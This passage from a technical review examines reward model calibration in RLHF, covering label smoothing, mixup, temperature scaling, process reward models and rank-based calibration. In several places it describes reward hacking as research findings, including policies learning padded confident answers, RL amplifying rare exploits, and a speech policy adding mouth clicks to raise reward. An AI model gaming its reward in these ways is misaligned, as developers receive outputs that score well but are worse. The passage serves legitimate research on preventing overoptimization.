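| Prompts | Responses scoring 0.9 | Correct among them |
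|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | 4,925 (98.5%) |
| Hard | 500 | 25 (5%) |
| Together | 5,500 | 4,950 (90%) |

If 10% of the responses scoring 0.1 are correct on both kinds of prompt, the pooled ECE is zero. Only one response in 20 to a hard prompt scores 0.9, but under best-of-100 sampling, 99.4% of hard prompts get at least one such response. Nearly every selected response therefore scores 0.9, but half of the selected responses now answer hard prompts, and only about 52% are correct. On the hard prompts, selection reduces the share of correct answers from about 10% to 5%.

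In real reward models, too, comparing responses within a prompt and comparing them across prompts are different abilities. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used reward models to pick the best-rated part of a large pool of responses to many prompts. The model that was most accurate within prompts picked a worse set than a model trained to match each prompt's average rating. This test was about selecting training data, where comparisons across prompts matter most. In best-of-n, comparisons within a prompt matter most, and a pooled calibration figure mixes the two abilities.

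Some papers use "calibrated" for a different operation, which compares responses to the same prompt. In *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a response's calibrated reward is the share of the original policy's responses to the same prompt that the reward model scores lower. This puts all prompts on one scale from 0 to 1, but the scale measures rank, so a response at 0.99 may still be wrong if the prompt is hard.

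### The same score from different responses

If calibration holds within each prompt, best-of-n and the ideal solution to the KL-penalized objective both preserve it. Both reweight responses by score alone, so the policy produces more high-scoring responses, but responses with the same score keep the same relative frequency.

In practice, reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a calibrated score stays calibrated. PPO changes weights that all responses share, so making one high-scoring response more likely also makes responses with similar features more likely. Suppose that among responses scoring 0.9, nine in ten are careful answers and one in ten is a confident, padded answer. If 95% of the careful answers and 45% of the padded ones are correct, then 90% of the whole group is correct, as the score implies. If padding is easier to learn and padded answers grow to eight in ten, only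 55% of the responses scoring 0.9 will be correct, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

Rare flaws matter more under reinforcement learning for the same reason. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that best-of-n can return only what the original policy samples. It has about a 0.1% chance of finding a one-in-a-million exploit in 1,000 draws, but reinforcement learning can make such an exploit common once the policy has sampled it.

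Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment provides some evidence of this dependence on method. Early in optimization, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to achieve the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward. The same average proxy reward therefore corresponded to different gold rewards under the two methods.

A reward model can stay calibrated while a policy is optimized against its score, but this isn't guaranteed. Calibration depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts and responses, and training the policy changes the responses. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge of answer correctness had an expected calibration error of 0.074 on the policy's own answers over 100 training steps, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen scoring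 model continued to rank answers equally well, but the best cut-off between right and wrong answers moved between 0.33 and 0.64.

### Confidence in a comparison

A pairwise probability is no better as a sign that the reward model is still reliable, because the margin behind it can be large when the model is extrapolating. For example, a reward model might learn to add 0.2 to the score for every 100 words, from training pairs that differ in length by at most 300 words. Its most extreme prediction on those pairs is σ(0.6), or 65%, and it may be perfectly calibrated there. If a policy then starts writing much longer responses, the model may have to compare two that differ by 2,000 words. The margin is then 4 and the predicted probability 98%, though no training pair differed by that much. Fitting the model more carefully doesn't remove the danger, because the comparisons may not determine how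 large a margin should be. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the gap between the learned and the true reward can grow without bound even when the Bradley-Terry loss is as low as possible.

A fall in confidence is just as ambiguous. A probability near one half may mean that raters disagree or that the model has too little information, and under best-of-n it can also result from selection. If the scores in the Gaussian example were Bradley-Terry scores, the two highest would differ on average by 0.76 at n = 10 and by about 0.4 at n = 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of 68% and 60%. The model's confidence in its first choice over its second would therefore fall as n rose, even though its scores were no less reliable.

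## Do label smoothing and mixup improve a reward model's calibration?

A reward model's margins, and therefore its probabilities, depend partly on how its training labels are written. The usual labels give the chosen response a 100% probability of winning, so the Bradley-Terry loss on a correctly ordered pair keeps falling as the margin grows. A network large enough to order all its training pairs correctly can keep lowering its loss by widening the margins, even for pairs on which people disagree, and so become overconfident. Label smoothing and mixup use softer labels to prevent this.

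### Label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the chosen response from 1 to 1 − ε and gives the remaining ε to the rejected response. If m is the reward margin between the two, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Because −log σ(−m) equals m − log σ(m), this simplifies to

loss = −log σ(m) + εm

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the second adds a cost of ε for every unit of margin. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, derive the same expression for a reward model that names the better of two responses. The slope of the loss is ε − (1 − σ(m)), which is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, so the loss is lowest at

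m = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

For ε = 0.05 this is ln 19, or 2.94. Widening the margin beyond that point now raises the loss.

| Margin | Predicted probability | Loss with hard labels | Loss with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.30 |

Papers define the amount of smoothing, ε, in two ways. *GRAM* assigns all of ε to the rejected response, so ε = 0.1 gives targets of 0.9 and 0.1. Work on classifiers usually spreads ε evenly over all classes, including the correct one, so with two classes ε = 0.1 gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05.

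The calculation so far assumes that every rater would choose the same response. Suppose instead that 73% of people prefer response A. With hard labels and enough data, the model learns a probability of 73%, which is correct. With ε = 0.05, the average target is 0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.05 = 0.707, so the model learns 70.7%. The labels already reflected the raters' disagreement, and smoothing adds uncertainty that isn't there. In general, if a share q of people prefer A, the model learns

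½ + (1 − 2ε)(q − ½)

With ε = 0.05, every probability moves a tenth of the way towards 50%. This improves calibration in a model that would otherwise be overconfident and worsens it in one that was already close to calibrated.

### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples. The training program picks two examples at random, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂, and draws a weight λ between 0 and 1. It then trains the network on the blend

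x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with the label y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

In mixup, a picture blended pixel by pixel from 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". The blending weight comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α is small, most weights are close to 0 or 1, so most blends look much like one of the two original pictures. When α is 1, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

A language network first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, so mixup can average embeddings even though it can't average words. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) mixed embeddings and found better calibration on three sentence and review classification tasks. They used a small network built for sentences, not a modern language model.

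If every preference pair lists the chosen response first, every label is 1, and mixup doesn't soften the labels because a blend of two 1s is still 1. The responses need to be in random order, so that about half of the blends combine opposite labels. Both responses in a pair also need the same mixing weight, because otherwise the arbitrary constant for each prompt no longer cancels.

Suppose mixup blends the outputs of the network's last layer, from which the model computes the reward as a weighted sum. The margin of a blend is then the blend of the two margins. If the original pairs both have a margin of m but opposite labels, and λ is 0.75, the blended margin is 0.75m − 0.25m = 0.5m. The target of 75% corresponds to a margin of 1.10, so the loss on this blend is lowest at m = 2.2. For blends of pairs with the same label, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. If α is 1 and all pairs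 have the same margin, the average loss over both kinds of blend is lowest at a margin of about 3.5, or a probability of 97%. In this case, mixup acts like mild label smoothing. Blending at an earlier layer also trains the network to give intermediate predictions for inputs that lie between real examples.

### Results from classifiers, 2019–2020

Researchers first measured how these methods affect calibration in networks that are small by today's standards, mostly image classifiers. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing greatly reduced ECE in all three systems they tested. Thulasidasan and colleagues compared it with mixup and got a less favourable result for label smoothing in some tests. In the table, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet is a larger collection with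 1,000.

| Task and network | Source | ECE, hard labels | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | Müller and colleagues | 0.150 | 0.024 | – |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | Müller and colleagues | 0.071 | 0.035 | – |
| English–German translation | Müller and colleagues | 0.056 | 0.019 | – |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Thulasidasan and colleagues | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.035 (α = 0.5), 0.091 (α = 1) |
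| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Thulasidasan and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.089 | 0.019 (α = 0.4), 0.100 (α = 1) |

Label smoothing improved calibration in the three systems with the highest initial errors and worsened it in the two with the lowest, as one would expect from a method that lowers confidence whether or not it is too high. Mixup can also lower confidence too much. It gave the lowest error in both comparisons when α was tuned, but with α = 1 it made the networks underconfident and roughly doubled or quadrupled their error. On ImageNet, mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing with the larger of two networks but not with the smaller one.

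Mixup changes both the inputs and the labels, so its benefit could come from either. To find out which, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended images as before but gave each blend the hard label of whichever image had more weight. The networks still trained on many varied new images, but most of the calibration benefit disappeared. Softer labels are therefore essential to mixup, so the problem of preference pairs with identical labels matters.

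Label smoothing can also improve calibration while losing other information. In the translation experiment, it lowered ECE but gave the correct words a lower log-likelihood, and Müller and colleagues couldn't remove that disadvantage by rescaling the outputs. They also trained small "student" networks to imitate larger "teachers" on handwritten digits. Smoothing reduced the teacher's error from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised the student's from 0.74% to 0.91%. Their explanation is that smoothing pulls all examples of a class towards the same outputs, erasing details such as which other classes an image resembles.

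Something similar could happen in a reward model. With ε = 0.05, if raters always prefer the better response, the target margin is 2.94 whether that response is slightly better or far better. A policy learns from differences in reward, much as a student learns from a teacher's outputs, so it might lose useful information about how much better one response is. None of these studies tested this directly.

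Combining soft labels with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, can also make calibration worse. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) trained three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mixup made all of them more accurate but worse calibrated, and strong label smoothing also harmed calibration. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the members disagree, and soft labels lower it further. If an ensemble's 90% predictions are right 90% of the time, shrinking them a tenth of the way towards 50% turns them into 86%, which is underconfident.

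To remedy this, the researchers checked each class after every pass over the data and applied mixup only where the ensemble's confidence was at least as high as its accuracy. In one kind of ensemble, this cut calibration error by more than 80% compared with ordinary mixup, while accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The effect was smaller on ImageNet, where ordinary mixup raised ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1% and the selective version lowered it to 1.5%. Preference data have no natural classes, but a developer could group pairs by topic or task type. Otherwise, a reward model ensemble trained with soft labels needs its own calibration check, because averaging well-calibrated members doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated ensemble.

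### Detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs

A warning signal has to separate reliable scores from unreliable ones, which better average calibration doesn't guarantee. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) studied systems that refuse to answer when their confidence is low. Such a system works well if wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones, whatever the exact probabilities are. Label smoothing made this ordering worse in image classification and in labelling the parts of street scenes, and more smoothing did more damage. To keep the error rate to 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed models had to reject nearly every image.

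The cause is that smoothing reduces confidence more for predictions that are likely to be right. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same property. Let q be the chance that a training label agrees with the model's pick. Compared with hard labels, smoothing adds an average push towards a smaller margin of

ε(2q − 1)

Label smoothing pushes the margin to narrow with a strength of 0.9ε when the pick has a 95% chance of being right, and zero when it has a 50% chance. When the pick is probably wrong, the push widens the margin instead. If the model fits all its data well, the order of its confidences stays the same, because every probability shrinks towards 50% by the same fraction. The order gets worse where the fit is poor, which is also where a developer most needs a warning.

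Xia and colleagues repaired most of the damage by normalizing each prediction's logits, the raw class scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. This doesn't work for a Bradley-Terry model because its confidence depends on a single margin, and dividing that margin by its own size leaves only the sign.

Mixup improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs in one small test. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of photographs, then measured how often it gave a familiar image higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. Compared with ordinary training, mixup raised this rate from 81% to 83% when the unfamiliar images were real photographs of new classes, and from 73% to 96% when they were random noise. The smaller gain is more relevant to reward models, because a policy that is exploiting one usually writes fluent text of an unusual kind, which is more like a photograph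 of a new class than like noise. Both results come from a single network and dataset.

Soft labels also do little to limit extrapolation. In the earlier example of a reward model that favours longer answers, smoothing with ε = 0.05 lowers the most extreme prediction on training pairs from 65% to 63%. For the unfamiliar difference of 2,000 words, the prediction falls only from 98% to 97%. Smoothing penalizes large margins on training pairs, but new responses can still have much larger ones.

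### Evidence from reward models

The clearest measurement of calibration comes from an experiment in which Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of training pairs. Swapping 30% of the labels lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of their UltraFeedback reward model from 0.183 to 0.086. Across four datasets and four base models, reward models trained with the same share of swapped labels kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy on held-out pairs.

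On average, swapping a share ε of the labels has the same effect on the loss as smoothing by ε. The experiment therefore roughly tests very strong label smoothing (ε = 0.3), and it suggests that smoothing can lower a reward model's ECE. The lower ECE may not mean much, though, because with 30% of labels swapped, a model that fits its data well never predicts more than 70%, however clear the better response is. As the share of swapped labels approached half, nearly all predictions moved close to 50%, where even a useless model can have a low ECE.

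*GRAM* tested label smoothing more directly, but measured accuracy and the resulting policy instead of calibration. Its reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts "A" or "B". It trains first on response pairs without preference labels, then on labelled pairs with smoothing of ε = 0.1. In the 3-billion-parameter version, smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on pairs like those in training, and from 82.1% to 83.6% on RewardBench. With 8 billion parameters, accuracy peaked near ε = 0.01 on pairs like those in training and at ε = 0.1 on RewardBench.

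Without the first stage of training, smoothing made less difference to accuracy. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 80.0% to 80.7% on RewardBench and lowered it from 80.3% to 79.5% on another benchmark. The policies trained against these models with PPO differed more. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the policy trained against the unsmoothed model won 6.8%, the one trained against the smoothed model won 8.8%, and the one trained with the full *GRAM* method won 12.6%.

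Wang and colleagues also tested for overoptimization with a separate gold reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the gold reward began to fall for the baseline reward models at a KL divergence of about 3 nats, or roughly 54 samples. With *GRAM*, it had still not begun to fall at 4.5 nats, or 244 samples. PPO gave a similar result. Because *GRAM* differs from the baselines in its first stage of training as well as in smoothing, these curves can't show how much smoothing contributed.

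Label smoothing usually softens every label by the same amount, even though some labels are more doubtful than others. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons. For each pair, they averaged the models' margins, meaning the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the one the rater rejected. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models scored the rejected response higher on average. GPT-4's labels matched the original labels for 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest.

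The researchers then smoothed only the labels of pairs with a negative average margin and added an adjustment to the loss based on each pair's average margin. This reward model was less accurate on the original validation set than a standard one at its best, but its performance was steadier on sets that GPT-4 had relabelled. During PPO without a KL penalty, the policy's KL divergence rose steadily, whereas with the standard reward model it rose sharply and fluctuated late in training. GPT-4 also judged the policy's answers to harmful prompts clearly better, with less improvement on helpfulness. The researchers measured accuracy and policy behaviour but not calibration, and they didn't test the selective smoothing without the loss adjustment.

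### Softer labels where data are scarce

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) varies the amount of smoothing with the amount of evidence. Its example has three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons between the first and second responses, but only one between the first and third. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the loss with hard labels is lowest when the third response's score is infinitely higher than the first's, and a policy that follows the scores picks a response worth 0 instead of 1.

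Ordinary label smoothing wouldn't change that choice. With ε = 0.05, the third response would score 2.94 above the first, so the model would be 95% confident in the wrong answer based on one comparison. A fixed ε sets the same limit on the model's confidence in its training pairs whether there is one comparison or a thousand.

Iterative data smoothing instead updates the labels during training. After each pass over the data, it replaces each label y with

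(1 − β)y + βp

where p is the model's current prediction and β sets the speed of the change. If β is 0.7, the label is 1 and the model predicts 60%, the new label is 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72. The model quickly learns comparisons that occur often, before their labels have moved far. It learns rare ones slowly, so their labels drift towards 50% and the scores involved stay near their starting values. In the example, the first response's score rises because of its many wins over the second, while the third response's score hardly changes.

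This comes closer than fixed smoothing to expressing epistemic uncertainty, but only if the updates stop in time. The paper's analysis shows that if they continue long enough, every label ends at 50%, including those backed by plenty of data.

Zhu and colleagues tested iterative smoothing on HH-RLHF, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model providing the labels and the gold reward. The test loss of smaller reward models began to rise after one or two passes through the data with hard labels, but kept falling with iterative smoothing. The researchers then used PPO to train policies against each method's best checkpoint. The gold reward started to fall within a few thousand steps with hard labels, but continued to rise with iterative smoothing. Test loss reflects both accuracy and calibration, so the lower loss doesn't show that calibration improved.

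### Mixup in a reward model

Only one experiment here used mixup in a reward model, and it was in speech synthesis. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a system to read text aloud with a given emotion. Its reward model classifies speech into five emotions rather than predicting preferences between responses. With an ordinary version of this reward model, the policy learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the reward but made the speech sound worse.

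The researchers added three regularizers, which are changes to training meant to prevent overfitting:

- Label smoothing, with a setting of 0.1.
- A form of mixup that overlays part of one recording on another and weights the two labels according to the length and loudness of the added part.
- Adversarial training, which alters the model's internal representation of a recording in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model on the altered version as well.

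They added the methods one at a time and measured how accurately the reward model recognized emotions in three other speech collections.

| Training | IEMOCAP (English) | MER2023 (Mandarin) | ESD (Mandarin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| With label smoothing | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
| With mixup as well | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| With adversarial training as well | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

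Mixup improved accuracy more than label smoothing did on all three collections, but the researchers tested it only in combination with smoothing. Listeners rated the policy trained with all three methods at 3.81 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.61 for the policy trained with the original reward model. The researchers did not run listening tests for each method separately, and they did not measure calibration.

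### How the evidence compares

| Study | Change to the labels | Reward model accuracy | Calibration | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 30% swapped | 79–95% of the original accuracy | ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086 | No test |
| Wang and colleagues, *GRAM* | Uniform smoothing | Up 1.5 points on RewardBench (3B model) | No test | Win rate rose from 6.8% to 8.8% (8B model without the first stage) |
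| Wang and colleagues, *Secrets of RLHF II* | Smoothing of doubtful labels, with a margin adjustment | Steadier on relabelled test sets | No test | Steadier PPO, better answers to harmful prompts |
| Zhu and colleagues | Iterative smoothing | No separate figure | Lower test loss, but no ECE | Gold reward kept rising |
| Wang and colleagues, *RRPO* | Smoothing, then mixup, then adversarial training | Higher on three speech collections | No test | More natural speech with all three |

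None of these studies compares mixup with label smoothing in a preference reward model, and the only one that reports ECE used swapped labels instead of either method. The classifier results slightly favour well-tuned mixup, but they don't establish which method is better for preference pairs, where it isn't obvious which layer to mix. A direct test would be to train the same reward model on the same comparisons with hard labels, label smoothing and mixup, and report accuracy, ECE and Brier score for each. Making the test relevant to overoptimization would also require repeating the measurements on responses from a policy at increasing KL divergence, since all the methods soften labels only on the data the reward model already has.

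## What can recalibration after training correct?

A developer has to choose label smoothing or mixup before training, but can recalibrate a reward model afterwards without changing its weights. The developer collects labelled pairs that weren't in the training data and fits a function that turns the model's outputs into better probabilities. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes one such method, temperature scaling, as widely used and often more effective than label smoothing. A likely reason is that recalibration measures the model's error and can raise or lower confidence to correct it, whereas label smoothing only lowers confidence.

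### Four ways to fit the function

Temperature scaling divides every reward margin m by one positive number T, the temperature:

P(A beats B) = σ(m/T)

A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on the held-out pairs.

For the 1,000 invented pairs used earlier to calculate ECE, the best value is about 1.86.

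| Original margin | Original confidence | Margin after scaling | New confidence | Picks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 90% | 1.18 | 76% | 75% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.45 | 61% | 65% |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and the Brier score from 0.226 to 0.217. The fit isn't perfect because the first row alone would need T = 2 and the second T = 1.37. Accuracy stays at 66% because dividing a margin by a positive number never changes its sign.

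Platt scaling fits a slope a and an offset b, and predicts σ(am + b). The offset is useful when the score represents the chance that a single answer is correct, because it can lower all the predictions of a model that overestimates this chance. For pairs, the offset must be zero, since two responses with equal scores must each have a 50% chance of winning. Platt scaling on pairs is therefore temperature scaling with a = 1/T.

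Histogram binning sorts the scores into bins of equal width and replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It orders the outcomes by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the lower-scoring group has the higher success rate. Suppose four groups of equal size, in order of score, have success rates of 55%, 70%, 60% and 80%. Histogram binning keeps these figures, so the second group now ranks above the third. Isotonic regression gives both middle groups 65%, which creates a tie but does not reverse their order.

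More flexible methods need more labels. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of models that can decline to answer, fitted each temperature on about 300 labelled questions. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fitted a temperature for each of its reward models on 11,026 preference pairs and tested it on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. In the invented example, the standard error of T would be about 0.3 with 300 pairs and about 0.05 with 11,000. A ten-bin histogram fitted to 300 evenly spread pairs would have 30 pairs in each bin, so each bin's success rate would have a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

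Isotonic regression can also fit noise in a small sample. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) compared it with temperature scaling under four conditions. Isotonic regression made the Brier score worse in three of them, by 0.027 to 0.056, while temperature scaling improved it in all four, by at most 0.007. This evidence is weak because all four conditions come from one dataset and the Brier differences have no confidence intervals.

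### The ranking stays the same

Best-of-n picks the same response before and after temperature scaling. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, dividing the reward by T has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient λ by T:

average of r/T − λ · KL = (1/T) · (average of r − λT · KL)

The factor 1/T in front rescales the whole objective, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Suppose λ is 1 and two responses start out equally likely, but one scores 2 points higher. The optimal policy makes the higher-scoring response e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. Dividing the scores by 1.86 reduces this ratio to 2.9, and so does raising λ to 1.86.

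Any optimal policy produced with temperature scaling could therefore also be produced by changing λ instead. With λ fixed, a T above 1 keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which may prevent some overoptimization, but it doesn't change the highest gold reward available by varying λ. To show that temperature scaling produces a better policy, an experiment needs to compare policies at equal KL divergence. Otherwise, the improvement may only come from a stronger penalty.

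The other methods can also rescale margins nonlinearly, and the resulting margins can't serve as a reward. Suppose response A scores 1 point above B, and B scores 1 point above C. If the fitted function turns a margin of 1 into 0.8 and a margin of 2 into 1, then A should be 0.8 above B and B 0.8 above C. That would put A 1.6 above C, but the function gives a margin of only 1, so no three scores can match all three margins. The developer could instead apply an increasing function directly to the scores, such as one that compresses the top of the range. This would reduce what a policy gains from an extreme score, but by the same amount for good and bad responses with that score.

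### Using more than the score

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression adjust a prediction using only its confidence, so they make the same adjustment to two kinds of input that have the same confidence. In the earlier example of programs and poems, opposite errors cancel at 70% confidence, so these methods would have no average error to correct there.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that these two methods were less effective in regions with large systematic errors than a correction that depends on the input. Their method takes a prediction f and the estimated local error δ, meaning the true probability minus the prediction, and computes

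f − f · tanh(α|δ|) if δ is negative, or f + (1 − f) · tanh(α|δ|) if δ is positive

The tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose α on validation data. With α = 1, a prediction of 0.7 and an estimated error of −0.2 give 0.56. Programs and poems can now get different probabilities, but only because the researchers could estimate δ from labelled examples of similar inputs.

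*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds information more simply, by combining a language model judge's score with other features, such as response length, before applying isotonic regression to the combined index. Including length made the ranking more accurate, because judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality. Isotonic regression on the score alone couldn't have removed this bias, because it never moves a lower-scoring response above a higher-scoring one.

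### Process reward models

The most detailed test of recalibration comes from process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Researchers often interpret the score as the chance that a language model will reach the right answer from that step. Unlike human preference, this chance is easy to measure by having the model finish the solution several times and counting the correct answers.

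Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, did this for 500 questions from the MATH training set. Each of six language models wrote eight solutions per question, then eight continuations from each step. The scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, overestimated how often these continuations succeeded, especially for weak language models and hard problems.

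Their remedy was to fine-tune the reward model on these success rates, using a small set of added weights. Instead of one score, it now predicts three quantiles of the success probability: the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. For each level β, with prediction r and measured success rate p, the loss is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes overestimating the success rate nine times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount. The loss is lowest when the true rate falls below the prediction 10% of the time, so the prediction is a cautious, low estimate.

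The researchers tested the median prediction on MATH500, which resembles the fine-tuning data, and on 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). These are averages over the six language models:

| Measure | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.168 | 0.095 | 0.307 | 0.056 |
| ECE | 0.168 | 0.108 | 0.377 | 0.069 |
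| Calibration error with all bins weighted equally | 0.168 | 0.144 | 0.410 | 0.231 |

ECE on AIME is low partly because the problems are hard. The language models solved between 0.4% and 14% of them on a single try, so predicting a low chance of success nearly everywhere already gives a small error. The error in the last row weights bins equally, which gives more influence to rare scores, and it is still 0.23 on AIME. After fine-tuning, those rare scores are probably the high ones, which matter most when a system selects the best-scoring solution.

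Park and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. These worked reasonably well where the scores were consistently too high, as they often were for the weakest language model, but generally failed on AIME. A score of 0.8 may be slightly too high for an easy problem and far too high for a hard one, and a function fitted on MATH questions makes the same correction to both. The fine-tuned model could also take into account the type of question and the position of the step, information the three simpler methods lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that the quantile loss itself caused the improvement.

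Better calibration helped the researchers decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99, this gives 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1, so sampling stops too early if the model overestimates p. With the original scores, one language model, R1-Qwen-7B, averaged about one attempt per MATH500 question and solved 75.7%. With the calibrated lower estimates, it used about 20 attempts and solved 85.7%, close to the 86.4% it achieved with 64 attempts. The researchers still ranked the solutions with the original scores, so this result doesn't show whether calibration helps pick better ones. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same source as the calibration data. That assumption fails for AIME and would fail for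 a policy that has changed in training.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) replaces the quantile loss with conditional optimal transport, which learns to map the model's scores to the distribution of actual outcomes for each kind of input. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide the error itself into two parts:

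score − success rate of the current policy = (score − success rate of the labelling policy) + (success rate of the labelling policy − success rate of the current policy)

A reward model's score for a partial solution can be wrong for two reasons. The first is the reward model's own error. The second is a difference in ability between the current policy and the labelling policy, the language model that generated the reward model's training data. A stronger or weaker language model has a different chance of finishing the same partial solution, so the score is too high when the current policy is weaker than the labelling policy.

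Their method, BayesianPRM, attaches several scoring heads to one network. A second, smaller network learns from held-out data how much weight to give each head for a given input. To counter overestimation, the method then multiplies each head's weight by e^(−r/β), where r is the head's score and β sets the strength of the adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose two heads start with equal weights and β is 0.2. If they score a response 0.9 and 0.5, the combined score is 0.55, but if both score it 0.7, the combined score is 0.7. BayesianPRM can therefore change the ranking of responses, unlike temperature scaling.

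On four benchmarks of questions about images, BayesianPRM lowered average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186 compared with a standard process reward model. Accuracy when selecting the best of 16 answers rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. This gain is small, given that results on single benchmarks varied by about half a point to a point between training runs. Removing either of the method's two steps lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

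### Ranks instead of probabilities

The calibrated rewards in *InfAlign* are ranks from 0 to 1 within each prompt, not probabilities that a response is good. Balashankar and colleagues estimated the ranks from 100 of the original policy's responses to each prompt. Their error bound for this sample size gives a 95% probability that all the estimated ranks for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones.

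Balashankar and colleagues prove that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores before converting them to ranks leaves the ranks unchanged. Temperature scaling at that stage would therefore have no effect.

Converting scores to ranks can still change what PPO learns, because the conversion differs from prompt to prompt. It stretches score differences where the original responses scored close together and compresses them where the scores were far apart, which changes how strongly PPO updates the policy on each prompt. In the paper's experiments, the conversion gave better win rates at a given KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar win rates on summarization. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

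Balashankar and colleagues also claim that calibration makes reward models less prone to reward hacking. To test this, they planted a phrase at the start of the preferred responses in the training data ("Sure" for helpfulness and a short refusal for harmlessness). They put the phrase on the rejected responses in the test data instead, so that a reward model relying on it would choose wrongly. The calibrated models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

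The ranking method can't explain this result on its own. If the response with the planted phrase has the higher score, its rank is also higher or tied. Ties can happen when both responses score above all 100 samples, and giving half credit for them would help a model that was wrong more often than right. A more likely explanation is that the researchers trained a separate reward model on calibrated scores, and that it learned to rely less on the phrase. The paper mentions training both calibrated and uncalibrated reward models.

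Either way, the experiment measured accuracy on pairs with one known, artificial cue. It didn't involve training a policy that could search for new weaknesses, so it gives little support to the broader claim about reward hacking. It also doesn't show whether calibrated probabilities would have the same effect.

Ranks may also limit reward hacking because a response that scores above all 100 samples gets a calibrated reward of 1, the maximum, so the policy gains nothing by pushing the raw score further. But this ceiling also removes the incentive to make a very good response even better.

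### Why a fitted function goes out of date

A fitted function can go out of date when the mix of prompts changes, because the right correction may differ from prompt to prompt. Training can also make it out of date by changing the policy's responses.

Balashankar and colleagues plotted scores against ranks for 100 responses to each of ten helpfulness prompts, and the shape of the curve varied from prompt to prompt. A single function fitted to all the prompts is a compromise between their curves, and the best fit depends on the mix of prompts.

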